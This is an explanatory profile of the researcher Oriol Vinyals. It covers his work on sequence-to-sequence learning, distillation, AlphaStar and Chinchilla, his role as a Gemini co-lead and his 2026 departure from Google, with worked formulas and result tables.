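# Oriol Vinyals at Google and DeepMind, 2013 to 2026: research, leadership and public views

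## Who is Oriol Vinyals, and what did he contribute at Google Brain?

Oriol Vinyals, born in Sabadell, Catalonia, in 1983, is a machine-learning researcher who worked at Google for thirteen years. He started at Google Brain, the company's deep-learning research team in California, then moved to DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. After Google merged the two in 2023, he helped direct the technical work on Gemini, its family of large AI models.

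Two papers Vinyals co-wrote at Brain still matter to how language models work. One, on sequence-to-sequence learning, showed that neural networks on their own could translate sentences better than an established statistical system. The networks produced the translation one word at a time, much as chatbots now produce their answers. The other, on distillation, described how to train a small model to imitate a large one, and Google uses a version of this method to make the cheaper Gemini models.

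Different pages give him different titles, so each title below carries the date of the page that used it.

- **2013:** PhD in electrical engineering and computer sciences, University of California, Berkeley.
- **2013:** researcher at Google Brain. Jeff Dean, one of Google's earliest engineers, recruited him that year, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind shakeup*.
- **2016:** move to DeepMind in London. Ara's *Oriol Vinyals* (2025), a newspaper interview, gives the year, and Parkin, in *Oriol Vinyals*, a profile for a 2016 list of young innovators, already places him there.
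- **2019 or soon after:** senior staff research scientist, in Khipu's *Oriol Vinyals*, an undated biography from after AlphaStar, the StarCraft-playing system whose development he led, first beat a professional.
- **2022:** principal scientist and deep learning team lead, in a speaker biography from MIT Technology Review. The host of Lex Fridman Podcast's *Oriol Vinyals* introduced him the same year as research director.
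- **2023 to 2026:** technical co-lead of Gemini.
- **November 2025:** vice-president of research, in Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya's *Oriol Vinyals, doctor honoris causa* (2025), the programme for an honorary degree from his old university.
- **5 August 2026:** departure from Google to found the company Discovery Loop with Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) still calls him a DeepMind vice president.

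Ara dates Vinyals's vice-presidency to 2016, which does not fit his titles in 2022. The interviewer probably combined the year Vinyals joined DeepMind with the post he held by 2025.

### Networks, training and reward

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Researchers train it by giving it examples and changing the weights a little at a time so that its outputs move closer to the right ones. Vinyals said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people are drawn to this method because nearly the same recipe works on many problems. The recipe is to start with blank weights and supply plenty of inputs with their desired outputs. His example was image classification, in which the network assigns a picture to one of a thousand categories.

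A language model is a network that assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a reward that depends on the result, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely without using correct answers. Vinyals told Ara that he honed his deep learning at Brain and took up reinforcement learning when he went to London. Both Brain papers rely on training from examples.

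### Sequence-to-sequence learning

In 2014, standard deep networks needed inputs and outputs of a fixed size. Photographs can all have the same number of pixels, but sentences vary in length, and a sentence's French translation may have a different number of words in a different order. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) overcame this limit by using two networks, one after the other. Both were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a sequence step by step and can retain information over long stretches. The paper won a test-of-time award at the NeurIPS conference in 2024.

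1. The first LSTM, the encoder, reads the input sentence one word at a time. At each word it updates its hidden state, a set of numbers that carries forward what it has read so far.
2. When the sentence ends, the encoder's last hidden state becomes the summary of the whole sentence, a vector $v$ of fixed size.
3. The second LSTM, the decoder, starts from $v$ and computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary as the first word of the translation.
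4. The system picks a likely word and feeds it back in, and the decoder computes probabilities for the next one. This goes on until the decoder produces an end-of-sentence marker.

In symbols, with input words $x_1, \ldots, x_T$ and output words $y_1, \ldots, y_{T'}$:

$$p(y_1, \ldots, y_{T'} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T'} p(y_t \mid v, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The probability of a whole translation is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the summary $v$ and the words before it. If the decoder gives the three words of a translation probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, and the end marker 0.8, the whole translation has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.144. Training increases the logarithm of this probability for the correct translations in the data. The end marker lets the model compare sentences of any length.

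Choosing the most likely word at each step can produce a poor sentence, so Vinyals and his two co-authors used beam search. This method keeps a few of the best partial translations, extends each with every possible next word, and again keeps only the best few.

They tested the method on English-to-French translation, using 12 million sentence pairs from a standard public dataset (304 million English words and 348 million French ones). Each model had four encoder layers, four decoder layers and 384 million parameters in total, and it represented every sentence as 8,000 numbers. Training took about ten days on a machine with eight graphics processors. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures, out of 100, how far the word sequences in a machine translation overlap with those in a human one. They compared the results with those of a phrase-based statistical system, which builds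 translations from short stretches of text.

| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Single LSTM, input in normal order | 26.17 |
| Single LSTM, input reversed | 30.59 |
| Phrase-based baseline | 33.30 |
| Five LSTMs together, input reversed | 34.81 |
| Phrase-based candidates, re-ranked with the five LSTMs | 36.5 |
| Best earlier result on the task | 37.0 |

Beating the baseline took five networks averaged together. A single network scored almost three points below the baseline, and no version matched the best result of the day. People were impressed that a fairly plain network with almost no built-in knowledge of language had got this far, even though it could produce only 80,000 French words. It replaced every other word with a marker for "unknown", which lowered its BLEU score each time. In one sample, the marker replaced the surname of an Audi board member.

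For the second row of the table, Sutskever and colleagues fed in the English words backwards and left the French in its normal order. In their main comparison, the score rose from 25.9 to 30.6. Take a sentence a, b, c with the translation α, β, γ. In the normal order, each word is three steps from its counterpart. Reversed, the sequence is c, b, a, α, β, γ, and the distances become one step for a, three for b and five for c. The average is still three, but the first word of the translation is now right beside its source. They believed that this made it easier for training to get started, though they said they had no complete explanation. They had expected the gain only in the early part of each translation. Long sentences also improved a good deal, with no loss of quality up to about 35 words and only a slight loss beyond that.

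Sutskever, Vinyals and Le credit Nal Kalchbrenner and Phil Blunsom as the first to turn a whole input sentence into a vector and then back into a sentence. Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues had also built a similar pair of networks that year, mainly to improve an existing statistical system. *Multi-task Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2015) names both Cho's paper and the Google paper as the origin of the encoder-decoder framework. The Google paper's contribution was to show that direct translation worked at scale.

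Vinyals soon found that the program could also work from images. He told Parkin that he changed one line of code so that it took in an image instead of French text. The next day he gave it a photograph of a busy market stall, and it returned "A group of people standing in the market buying fruits." By 2016, Google was building the technology into its image search. Vinyals and his coworkers also developed Smart Reply, which suggests short answers to emails in Gmail.

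The weak point of the design was the vector $v$. It held the same 8,000 numbers whether the sentence had five words or fifty, and the decoder could not go back to the input to check a name or a number. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Cho and Yoshua Bengio had already proposed a remedy in 2014, the attention mechanism, which keeps the encoder's state at every input word. Before producing each output word, the decoder computes a weight for every input position and draws most on the positions with the highest weights. To produce the French word for "market", for example, it can draw mainly on the state at "market".

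Sutskever and colleagues cite this work, and their single reversed LSTM outscored it, 30.59 to 28.45. The two systems also differed in size and vocabulary, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of attention itself. A year later, *Multi-task Sequence to Sequence Learning* described attention as crucial for this kind of model, citing several groups' results.

In 2017 another Google team, led by Ashish Vaswani, introduced the transformer. It drops the word-by-word LSTM and uses attention throughout, which lets the computer process all the words of a training text at once. Transformers replaced LSTMs in translation and then in most language work. Large language models no longer use the network that Vinyals and his co-authors built, but they still use the formula above to compute a probability for each next word, given everything before it.

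Biographies of Vinyals usually list TensorFlow, Google's software library for building neural networks, as a third item from these years. Google Research's *Oriol Vinyals* says that Google Translate and Google's speech products use TensorFlow, sequence-to-sequence learning and distillation for billions of queries a day. The sentence is nearly identical in MIT Technology Review's biography, so the two pages count as one piece of evidence. Neither explains what he did on TensorFlow.

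### Distillation

Training several networks and averaging their answers, as the translation paper did with five, reliably improves predictions. But every request then has to run through every network, which takes a lot of computation when there are millions of users. Rich Caruana and colleagues had shown in 2006 that one small model could capture much of what such a group had learned. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) developed a more general method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), a thesis from later that year, traces the technical term "knowledge distillation" to their paper.

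The method uses the probabilities that the teacher assigns to wrong answers. A network that classifies pictures may give a picture of a BMW a probability of almost 1 of being a BMW, but it also gives every other class a tiny probability, and the one for a garbage truck is many times larger than the one for a carrot. Those ratios contain information about which things resemble each other, which an ordinary label such as "BMW" leaves out. But a probability of one in a million has almost no effect on training, even if it is informative.

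The authors' answer was to soften the teacher's output. A network first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities $q_i$ with a function called the softmax, to which they added a temperature $T$:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Take three classes with scores of 5, 2 and 0.

| Temperature | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
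| T = 1 | 0.947 | 0.047 | 0.006 |
| T = 5 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

At the normal temperature of 1, the teacher's output adds little to the bare label. At a temperature of 5, the classes keep the same order, but the second and third have probabilities large enough for a student to learn from. The student trains at the same high temperature as the teacher and returns to 1 when it is used. Training on the correct labels as well, with a smaller weight, helps when they are available. The training signal from the teacher's probabilities shrinks in proportion to $1/T^2$, so Hinton, Vinyals and Dean multiply it by $T^2$ to keep its balance with the signal from the correct labels steady when they change the temperature.

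Caruana's group had trained the student to copy the teacher's raw scores directly, and this turns out to be a special case. If the teacher's scores are $v_i$ and there are $N$ classes, then at high temperatures the gradient (the direction and size of each training correction) for the student's score $z_i$ comes to roughly

$$\frac{1}{NT^2}(z_i - v_i)$$

provided that both sets of scores average zero. That correction simply pulls the student's scores towards the teacher's. At lower temperatures the student pays less attention to classes that the teacher considers hopeless, whose scores may be mostly noise. Very small students did best at these middling temperatures.

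The first experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was trained to match the large network's soft outputs, the probabilities it assigned to each digit. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training material. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they corrected a single number, its bias against answering "3". It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the large network gave to "3" when shown other digits.

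For speech, they used a slightly outdated version of the model behind Android voice search, with about 85 million parameters, trained on 2,000 hours of spoken English. Averaging the outputs of ten copies raised the share of short sound frames classified correctly from 58.9% to 61.1%. A single distilled model of the original size reached 60.8%, keeping more than 80% of the gain while needing a tenth of the computation to run. The word error rate fell only slightly, from 10.9% to 10.7%, for both the ten models and the distilled one.

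A second speech test gave stronger evidence for soft targets. A model trained on 3% of the data with ordinary labels reached 44.5% accuracy. With the same 3% and soft targets from a teacher trained on all the data, it reached 57.0%, close to the 58.9% achieved with the full data.

The largest experiment used JFT, an internal Google collection of 100 million images with 15,000 labels. Google's main network had been training on it for about six months, and training ten more would have taken years. Vinyals and his co-authors instead copied the finished network 61 times and trained each copy for a few days as a specialist in 300 easily confused classes, such as types of bridge or models of car. Adding the specialists raised accuracy from 25.0% to 26.1%, a relative gain of 4.4%. At the end of the paper, they wrote that they had "not yet shown" that they could distil the specialists back into one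 network.

Vinyals now tells the distillation story differently. In 2026 he, Dean, Noam Shazeer and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who all held leading roles on Gemini, looked back on the project in a recorded conversation. The speaker labels in The Transcript Desk's edited transcript, *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, are not fully reliable (a joke about having twins is attributed to Vinyals at the start and to Shazeer a few minutes later). The attribution of the distillation story to Vinyals is more reliable, because the speaker was still writing a PhD thesis when Dean recruited him, which is true only of Vinyals among the four. Dean had also told a version of the story that February in a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*.

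| | Hinton and colleagues, 2015 | Vinyals, 2026 | Dean, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 100 million | 300 million | 300 million |
| Specialist models | 61 | 50 | "maybe 50" |
| Specialists distilled into one model? | Not yet | Yes, and much more accurate | Describes the aim, gives no result |

Dean and Vinyals may both be thinking of later experiments. Google researchers were writing about a 300-million-image version of JFT by 2017, and the team had good reason to finish the work after the paper came out. Or the two men may be misremembering the figures after eleven years. Dean's account supports the larger dataset and the rough number of specialists, but Vinyals's memory is the only evidence that the distillation succeeded.

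In the conversation, Vinyals said that Geoffrey Hinton had tried the idea on MNIST, which was small enough for a laptop, and that he himself wanted to show that it worked at scale. He remembered sitting at Dean's desk while Dean wrote the C++ code for it. The paper lists Hinton and Vinyals as equal contributors.

Vinyals said that Google's recipe for distilling its models has become "even simpler", according to The Transcript Desk. One excellent teacher now trains one student, without the temperature tricks or the 50 teachers, and with modest changes to the original method. Dean similarly told Latent Space that the team now often uses one much larger model where it once used an ensemble. The students include Gemini's fast, cheap Flash models. For several generations, each new Flash has matched or beaten the previous version of the larger, more expensive Pro, which Vinyals said he had not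 expected to keep happening. Dean explained that a small model can go over the same data many times and keep improving, because the large model's scores carry more information than plain labels. Google therefore has to build the large model first.

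## What was AlphaStar, and how well did it play?

AlphaStar was DeepMind's system for playing StarCraft II, a science-fiction strategy game with a busy professional circuit. Vinyals led the project jointly with David Silver, who had earlier led DeepMind's work on the board game Go. An early version beat two professionals, but many players thought it had unfair advantages, so DeepMind slowed it down and narrowed its view of the map. In 2019 the restricted version reached Grandmaster, the top league on the game's official servers, and placed above 99.8% of ranked players in Europe, though the very best players could still beat it.

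### Why StarCraft II

Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources to pay for buildings and then an army. A player who loses every building loses the game. Players choose from three races (Terran, Protoss and Zerg), each of which has its own units and needs its own tactics.

Unlike chess players, who take turns and see the whole board, StarCraft players act at the same time and see only what is near their own units, so they have to send out scouts. Synced (2019) reported that Vinyals gave this hidden information as one reason for choosing the game. A game lasts about ten minutes on average, and an early choice of building may decide a battle thousands of actions later. Each action combines a type of order, any subset of the player's units, a target and a choice of when to next observe the game, which gives about $10^{26}$ possibilities at every step, compared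 with 18 in an Atari game. There is also no single best strategy, because every army has some other army that beats it.

In 2010 Vinyals was on the Berkeley team that won the first annual contest for StarCraft programs, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. Most programs in these contests followed hand-written rules. He remembered wondering at the time about using machine learning instead, "but it was just too early".

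In 2017 DeepMind and Blizzard, the maker of StarCraft II, released a research environment for the game. In *StarCraft II*, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) described an interface for programs, a set of recorded human games and seven mini-games, including one where a soldier walks to a beacon. Their first learning agents played the mini-games about as well as a novice but made no significant progress on the full game.

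### Learning from people, then from play

In October 2019, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues published *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* in *Nature*, explaining how they had trained the finished system. They first trained a network to predict each player's next action in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, then trained it further on 16,000 games won by very strong players. This imitation alone produced an agent that outranked 84% of human players.

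AlphaStar's network used a transformer to process the list of visible units and an LSTM to carry forward information from earlier in the game. It built each action piece by piece, much as a sequence-to-sequence decoder builds a sentence.

Choosing units was awkward because a player's list of units changes constantly as some die and others appear, whereas a translation network picks words from a fixed vocabulary. Vinyals had developed a solution, the pointer network, with Meire Fortunato and Navdeep Jaitly in 2015. It scores every item in the input and turns the scores into probabilities, so the possible answers are the inputs themselves. The attention mechanism computes similar weights but uses them to mix the inputs, while a pointer network uses them as its output. To select a squad, the network points to one unit, takes that choice into account and points to the next.

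The team added parts to the imitation agent one at a time and tested each version against the game's built-in "elite" bot. Adding the pointer network raised the agent's win rate from 7% to 36%. The transformer raised it to 71%, and a method for placing information about units on the map raised it to 87%.

After the imitation stage, the agents trained by reinforcement learning, playing one another for a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A reward that arrives after thousands of actions does not show which of them were good, so the system also learned to estimate who was winning at each moment. During training only, this estimate also used information about the opponent's side of the game. Without that information, the agent's win rate in one test fell from 82% to 22%.

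Reinforcement learning on its own would rarely find a good new strategy. If an agent that has learned to fight with ground troops tries building aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so training pushes it back to ground troops. The researchers therefore used human play throughout training. Through a form of distillation, they penalised agents whose action probabilities drifted from those of the imitation network, and they sometimes rewarded agents for following an opening from a human game.

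### The league

Plain self-play, where an agent trains against its current self, can cycle through strategies without improving overall. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that favours rock learns to switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, each time beating its previous version. One remedy, fictitious self-play, is to play against all past versions equally, but then most games are against opponents the agent already beats.

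AlphaStar's answer was prioritised fictitious self-play, which picks opponents according to how hard they are. Agent $A$ meets past opponent $B$ with probability

$$\frac{(1 - P[A \text{ beats } B])^p}{\sum_C (1 - P[A \text{ beats } C])^p}$$

where the sum runs over all the candidate opponents $C$, and a larger $p$ concentrates the games on the hardest ones. Take $p = 2$ and three opponents.

| Chance of beating the opponent | Weight | Share of games |
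|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 28% |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 71% |

An opponent that always loses gets no games. Struggling agents used a different weight, $x(1-x)$, where $x$ is the agent's chance of winning. With this weight, an agent plays 18%, 50% and 32% of its games against the same three opponents, so it mostly meets others near its own level.

The league had three kinds of agent, all initially trained by imitation. The system periodically froze a copy of each and added it to the pool of opponents.

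- **Main agents** tried to beat everyone. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against the whole pool of past players. The other 15% went to old main agents they could no longer beat and to past main exploiters.
- **Main exploiters** looked for weaknesses in the main agents. They restarted from the imitation network each time they added a copy to the pool.
- **League exploiters** looked for strategies that no player in the pool could beat, and restarted only some of the time.

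Fortune (2019) reported that Silver compared the exploiters to sparring partners that a boxer picks to work on one part of his technique. In one game, AlphaStar blocked a gap in a wall of buildings with a single unit. According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI*, Vinyals attributed this "especially" to the exploiters, which would have slipped through the gap.

The researchers tested the parts of the method in a smaller setup with one map and only Protoss players. Ratings are in Elo, where a bigger lead over an opponent means a higher chance of winning. A bot that does nothing scores 0. From the third row on, each version adds something to the one above.

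| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| No human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| Penalty for drifting from human play | 1,400 |
| Human openings | 1,540 |
| Main exploiters | 1,693 |
| League exploiters | 1,824 |

Without human data, the agent was worse than the game's "very easy" bot, which had an Elo rating of 418. The two kinds of exploiter agent together added 284 points, a lead that corresponds to winning about 67% of games. Plain self-play reached a surprisingly high rating of 1,519, but the agent trained that way forgot more of what it had learned. Its worst win rate against its own past versions averaged 46%, compared with 71% when the team combined plain and prioritised self-play.

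The full league had 12 agents and trained for 44 days. Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that many academics used the same computing resources to train image models. That is hard to reconcile with the paper, because few university groups could have paid for the hardware it lists. The league used 384 of Google's specialised chips, 32 for each agent, plus the equivalent of 1,800 large processors to run the games.

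### Ten wins and a live loss

DeepMind first tested AlphaStar against professionals in private, with an earlier version of the system. On 12 December 2018 it beat Dario Wünsch, who plays as TLO, 5–0. A week later it beat Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, by the same score. The company announced the results on 24 January 2019 in a live broadcast and a blog post, *AlphaStar* (2019).

Every game was Protoss against Protoss on a single map. TLO normally plays Zerg, so he was not at his best. MaNa specialized in Protoss, and DeepMind ranked him among the ten strongest Protoss players. Including an extra game during the broadcast, the two men played 11 games, each against a different agent, so they could not study an opponent and plan for a rematch.

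MaNa won that last game. His opponent was a prototype that had to move a camera around the map, as people do, and had trained for only seven days. Korzekwa (2019) writes in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* that MaNa found a situation in which the prototype handled its units badly and kept exploiting this. Korzekwa attributed the loss mostly to the camera and the short training, though he allowed that all the agents may have had such flaws and that MaNa needed six games to find one. DeepMind had rated the prototype above 7,000 points on its internal leaderboard, which used the game's own rating scale. AlphaStar never reached that rating in its later test against the public, so the internal ratings were probably too high.

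### The fairness dispute

The ten winning agents could see every visible unit on the map at once, while a person sees one screenful at a time. Players complained even more about speed. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar had averaged 277 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and suggested that it had won by making better decisions.

Comparing average action rates can mislead, because professionals press many keys to no effect and TLO's rapid-fire hot-keys inflated his count. DeepMind added a clarification five days later, also acknowledging that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

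Korzekwa measured peak action rates over five seconds during fights in replays. Professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute, and he found no clear case above about 450. In every game against MaNa, AlphaStar peaked at nearly 500 or more, with perfect accuracy and no wasted clicks. He concluded that it had probably won through speed, though he thought this was harder to prove than many critics believed. Boing Boing reported that another critic, Aleksi Pietikäinen, suspected AlphaStar had picked up the human habit of pointless clicking. He thought DeepMind had not held the agents to human speeds because it could not get rid of the habit.

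DeepMind changed the rules for the next version, with TLO as an adviser. All agents had to use a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, according to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (October 2019), a second post with the same main title. Vinyals had given the January cap as the equivalent of 50 actions in five seconds.

TLO told Rock Paper Shotgun that the old style of play had been "a little bit degenerate", often relying on one type of unit and one perfect attack, and that more varied strategies appeared soon after the change. Tests in *Nature* partly fit this account. Doubling the new speed limit lowered the agent's Elo from 1,540 to 1,411, possibly because it spent its training on fine control of units. But an imitation agent with a camera beat the elite bot in 87% of games, compared with 96% for one without, so the full view AlphaStar had in January probably helped it.

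### Anonymous games on Battle.net

In July 2019, European players on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, could opt in to being matched against AlphaStar. The normal matchmaking system chose its opponents, who did not know when they were playing it. The researchers tested AlphaStar at three stages of training: after imitation only, after 27 days of league training and after the full 44 days.

Players began to identify AlphaStar after 50 games in the second stage. They noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games, and some of the actions in the replays looked close to impossible for a person. For the final stage of 30 games for each race, DeepMind spread the games over more accounts.

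| Race | Rating | Ranked players below | Wins out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 99.93% | 25 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 99.86% | 18 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 99.76% | 18 |

All three ratings are in the Grandmaster range. TLO's own rating was 6,336, higher than any of them.

According to Fortune, Vinyals told reporters that probably 50 to 100 players in the world could still beat AlphaStar. That looks low, because the percentages imply that, of about 90,000 ranked players in Europe alone, around 60 were above the Protoss agent and over 200 were above the Zerg agent, though some people may have held more than one of those accounts.

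Some coverage exaggerated the January wins. Tangermann's article was headlined *StarCraft Champion Trounced by AI*, but AlphaStar's opponents were TLO and MaNa. The reigning world champion was the Finnish player Joona Sotala, known as Serral, who had won the title at BlizzCon in 2018, as PC Gamer reported in *Serral becomes first non-Korean to win StarCraft 2's biggest prize*. When the *Nature* results came out, Scientific American noted that AlphaStar had not beaten the world's best player.

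The new limits did not settle the argument about fairness. AlphaStar still received lists of numbers instead of a picture, and these included details that people have to remember or work out, such as when an enemy unit can fire again. It could also select any group of its units directly and target places outside the camera view more accurately than a person can. TLO approved the conditions and called the play "very fair", but he was a co-author of the paper, so he was not an independent judge. Canaan and colleagues (2019) doubted that any game could offer a fair contest between people and machines, because the two differ in too many ways.

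Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland who reviewed the paper, called AlphaStar the strongest StarCraft program so far but said it was vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before and "not yet even close" to world-champion level. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledged that the anonymous Battle.net games did not directly measure how well AlphaStar would hold up against someone who played it repeatedly.

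### Who led the project

Vinyals and Silver led the team, according to the author notes in *Nature*, and are the paper's corresponding authors. Twenty of the 42 authors, including both leaders, are credited as equal contributors. Koray Kavukcuoglu and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, are among the five people listed as managing the project.

GamesBeat called Vinyals "research co-lead" in its report on the TLO and MaNa matches. According to The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4*, he also wrote in his August 2026 farewell note that he co-led AlphaStar. Accounts that name only Vinyals omit Silver, the other co-lead.

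### What became of the methods

DeepMind considered the StarCraft challenge complete after the *Nature* paper, but some of the team later returned to the game. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023), with Vinyals as last author, introduced a benchmark in which programs learn only from recordings of about 1.4 million human games and cannot practise in the game. The best agent won 90% of its games against the earlier AlphaStar agent trained by imitation alone, which is much weaker than the Grandmaster version. Several methods that do well on small benchmarks failed on this one, and some did not win a single game against the weakest opponent. The successful approach was to model how people play and how their games turn out, then use those predictions to choose better actions.

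The benchmark has no league, but similar ideas have been used in other games. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains a poker program against a rated league, a set of deliberately weak players and frozen past versions of itself. It takes its league from AlphaHoldem, an earlier poker system, so any influence from AlphaStar is indirect. AlphaStar's exploiters were meant to make the main agents harder to beat, whereas the poker program learns to take advantage of weak players.

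Researchers have also used self-play to train language models. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), one model acts as both a challenger that sets tasks and a solver that answers them. Both roles update the same network, so the method is closer to plain self-play than to AlphaStar's population of specialists.

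## How did he come to co-lead Gemini, and why did he leave Google?

Vinyals was leading some of DeepMind's work on large general-purpose models when Google merged the lab with Brain in 2023. He and Jeff Dean became joint technical leads of the combined project, Gemini, and Noam Shazeer joined them in 2024. On 5 August 2026 Vinyals left to found a company with Dean and two other colleagues. In his farewell post, he wrote that Dean had challenged him to take the next leap, and he did not complain about Google. Reporters blamed late models and burnout for Google's troubles that summer, but they did not quote Vinyals.

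### Large models at DeepMind

Vinyals co-wrote *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which changed how laboratories planned their largest models. The study examined how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between a bigger model and more training text.

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a model with $N$ parameters that trains on $D$ tokens, the number of arithmetic operations is roughly

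$$C \approx 6ND$$

Training takes about two operations per parameter per token to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. If $C$ is fixed, a model twice as large can be trained on only half as much text.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra computation to make models larger. Laboratories followed this advice and trained most of the largest models on about 300 billion tokens, regardless of the models' size.

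Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best balance in three ways. They trained models of several sizes for different lengths of time and noted which one had the lowest error at each level of computation. They also set nine fixed budgets and tried many model sizes on each. Very small models lacked capacity, and very large ones used up the budget before they had read enough text. Finally, they fitted a formula to all the results:

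$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. $E$ is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The $N$ term shrinks as the model grows, and the $D$ term shrinks as the training text grows, so a huge model trained on little text still has a large avoidable error.

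The three estimates were close to one another but far from Kaplan's. The table shows how much model size and training text should grow when the computing budget grows tenfold.

| Estimate | Model size | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's group, 2020 | 5.5 times | 1.8 times |
| Lowest error at each level of computation | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| Best size for each fixed budget | 3.1 times | 3.2 times |
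| Fitted formula | 2.9 times | 3.5 times |

Part of the disagreement came from the training schedule. Researchers make the corrections to a model smaller as training goes on, and results are best when the rate of decrease matches the length of the run. Kaplan's group used the same schedule for every model and measured errors partway through, which made short runs look worse than they could have been. Many of its models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of DeepMind's had more than 500 million.

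To test their estimate, the DeepMind researchers trained a new model, Chinchilla, with about the same computation as the laboratory's earlier Gopher.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 1 | 20 |
| Operations, from $6ND$ | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |

Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, and also beat a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, it averaged 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. It was a quarter of Gopher's size, so it also took much less computing power to run.

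*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which attempted to replicate the original paper's results from partially reconstructed data, disputed its confidence intervals. The advice to increase model size and training text together does not depend on the precision of the estimates.

Developers have since moved away from Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter for a different reason. The ratio gives the lowest error for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model, which can be far larger for a popular product. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now train small models on much more text than the ratio recommends because small models are cheap to run. Google's distilled Flash models are also meant to reduce running costs. According to The Transcript Desk, one of Gemini's leads said in May 2026 that current models were not much bigger than those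 of three or four years earlier but could do far more.

The Chinchilla paper lists Vinyals as one of 22 authors but not as one of the four equal contributors, so he deserves only part of the credit.

He also co-wrote *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) with 19 others. The paper describes Gato, a project led by Scott Reed that trained a single network with 1.2 billion parameters to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. The team converted everything from words to button presses into tokens. On more than 450 of 604 tasks, Gato scored more than halfway from random play to the level of the specialist systems it had learned from.

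### One project instead of two

Google now had two laboratories building large language models separately. While DeepMind worked on Gopher and Chinchilla, Dean was helping to direct Brain's PaLM models and Pathways, a project to build a single model for many kinds of task. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google feared for its search business and declared a "code red", as Nolan (2026) recalls in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*.

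Dean thought it was silly to divide the work. In their recorded conversation, he told the other Gemini leads that he had argued against it in a half-page memo because the best ideas and the computing power were spread across teams that hardly collaborated. He added that Google should probably publish the memo.

Vinyals said Gemini began in early 2023. That April, Google announced that Brain and DeepMind would merge into Google DeepMind, with Demis Hassabis as chief executive. Dean said the name Gemini, Latin for "twins", came from bringing the two efforts together.

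Google's products already used many separate machine-learning models. According to The Transcript Desk, Vinyals thought a single model more powerful than the average of these would obviously be a big step forward, but he was less sure at the time that Google could build a whole product around it. Dean remembered the merger as organisationally complicated, partly because of the eight-hour time difference between London and California.

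Dean and Vinyals were sensible choices to lead Gemini because Dean had co-founded Brain and Vinyals had led general-purpose model work at DeepMind. They had also worked together on distillation.

Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, had left Google before Gemini began. He co-founded the chatbot company Character.ai, frustrated that Google was slow to release the chatbot he had helped build. Google brought him back in 2024 through a licensing deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion, according to Kahn's *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (2026). He, Dean and Vinyals were then Gemini's three co-leads. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer*, the host introduced his guests as "two of Gemini's co-leads".

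### What the co-leads did

The leads described a loose division of work in May 2026. Dean was thinking about future hardware for running models, and Shazeer concentrated on the models themselves. Vinyals had also been working on models but was now going "very deep into agents", Kavukcuoglu said. Kavukcuoglu looked after Gemini's overall direction, its place in Google's products and the efficiency of the operation.

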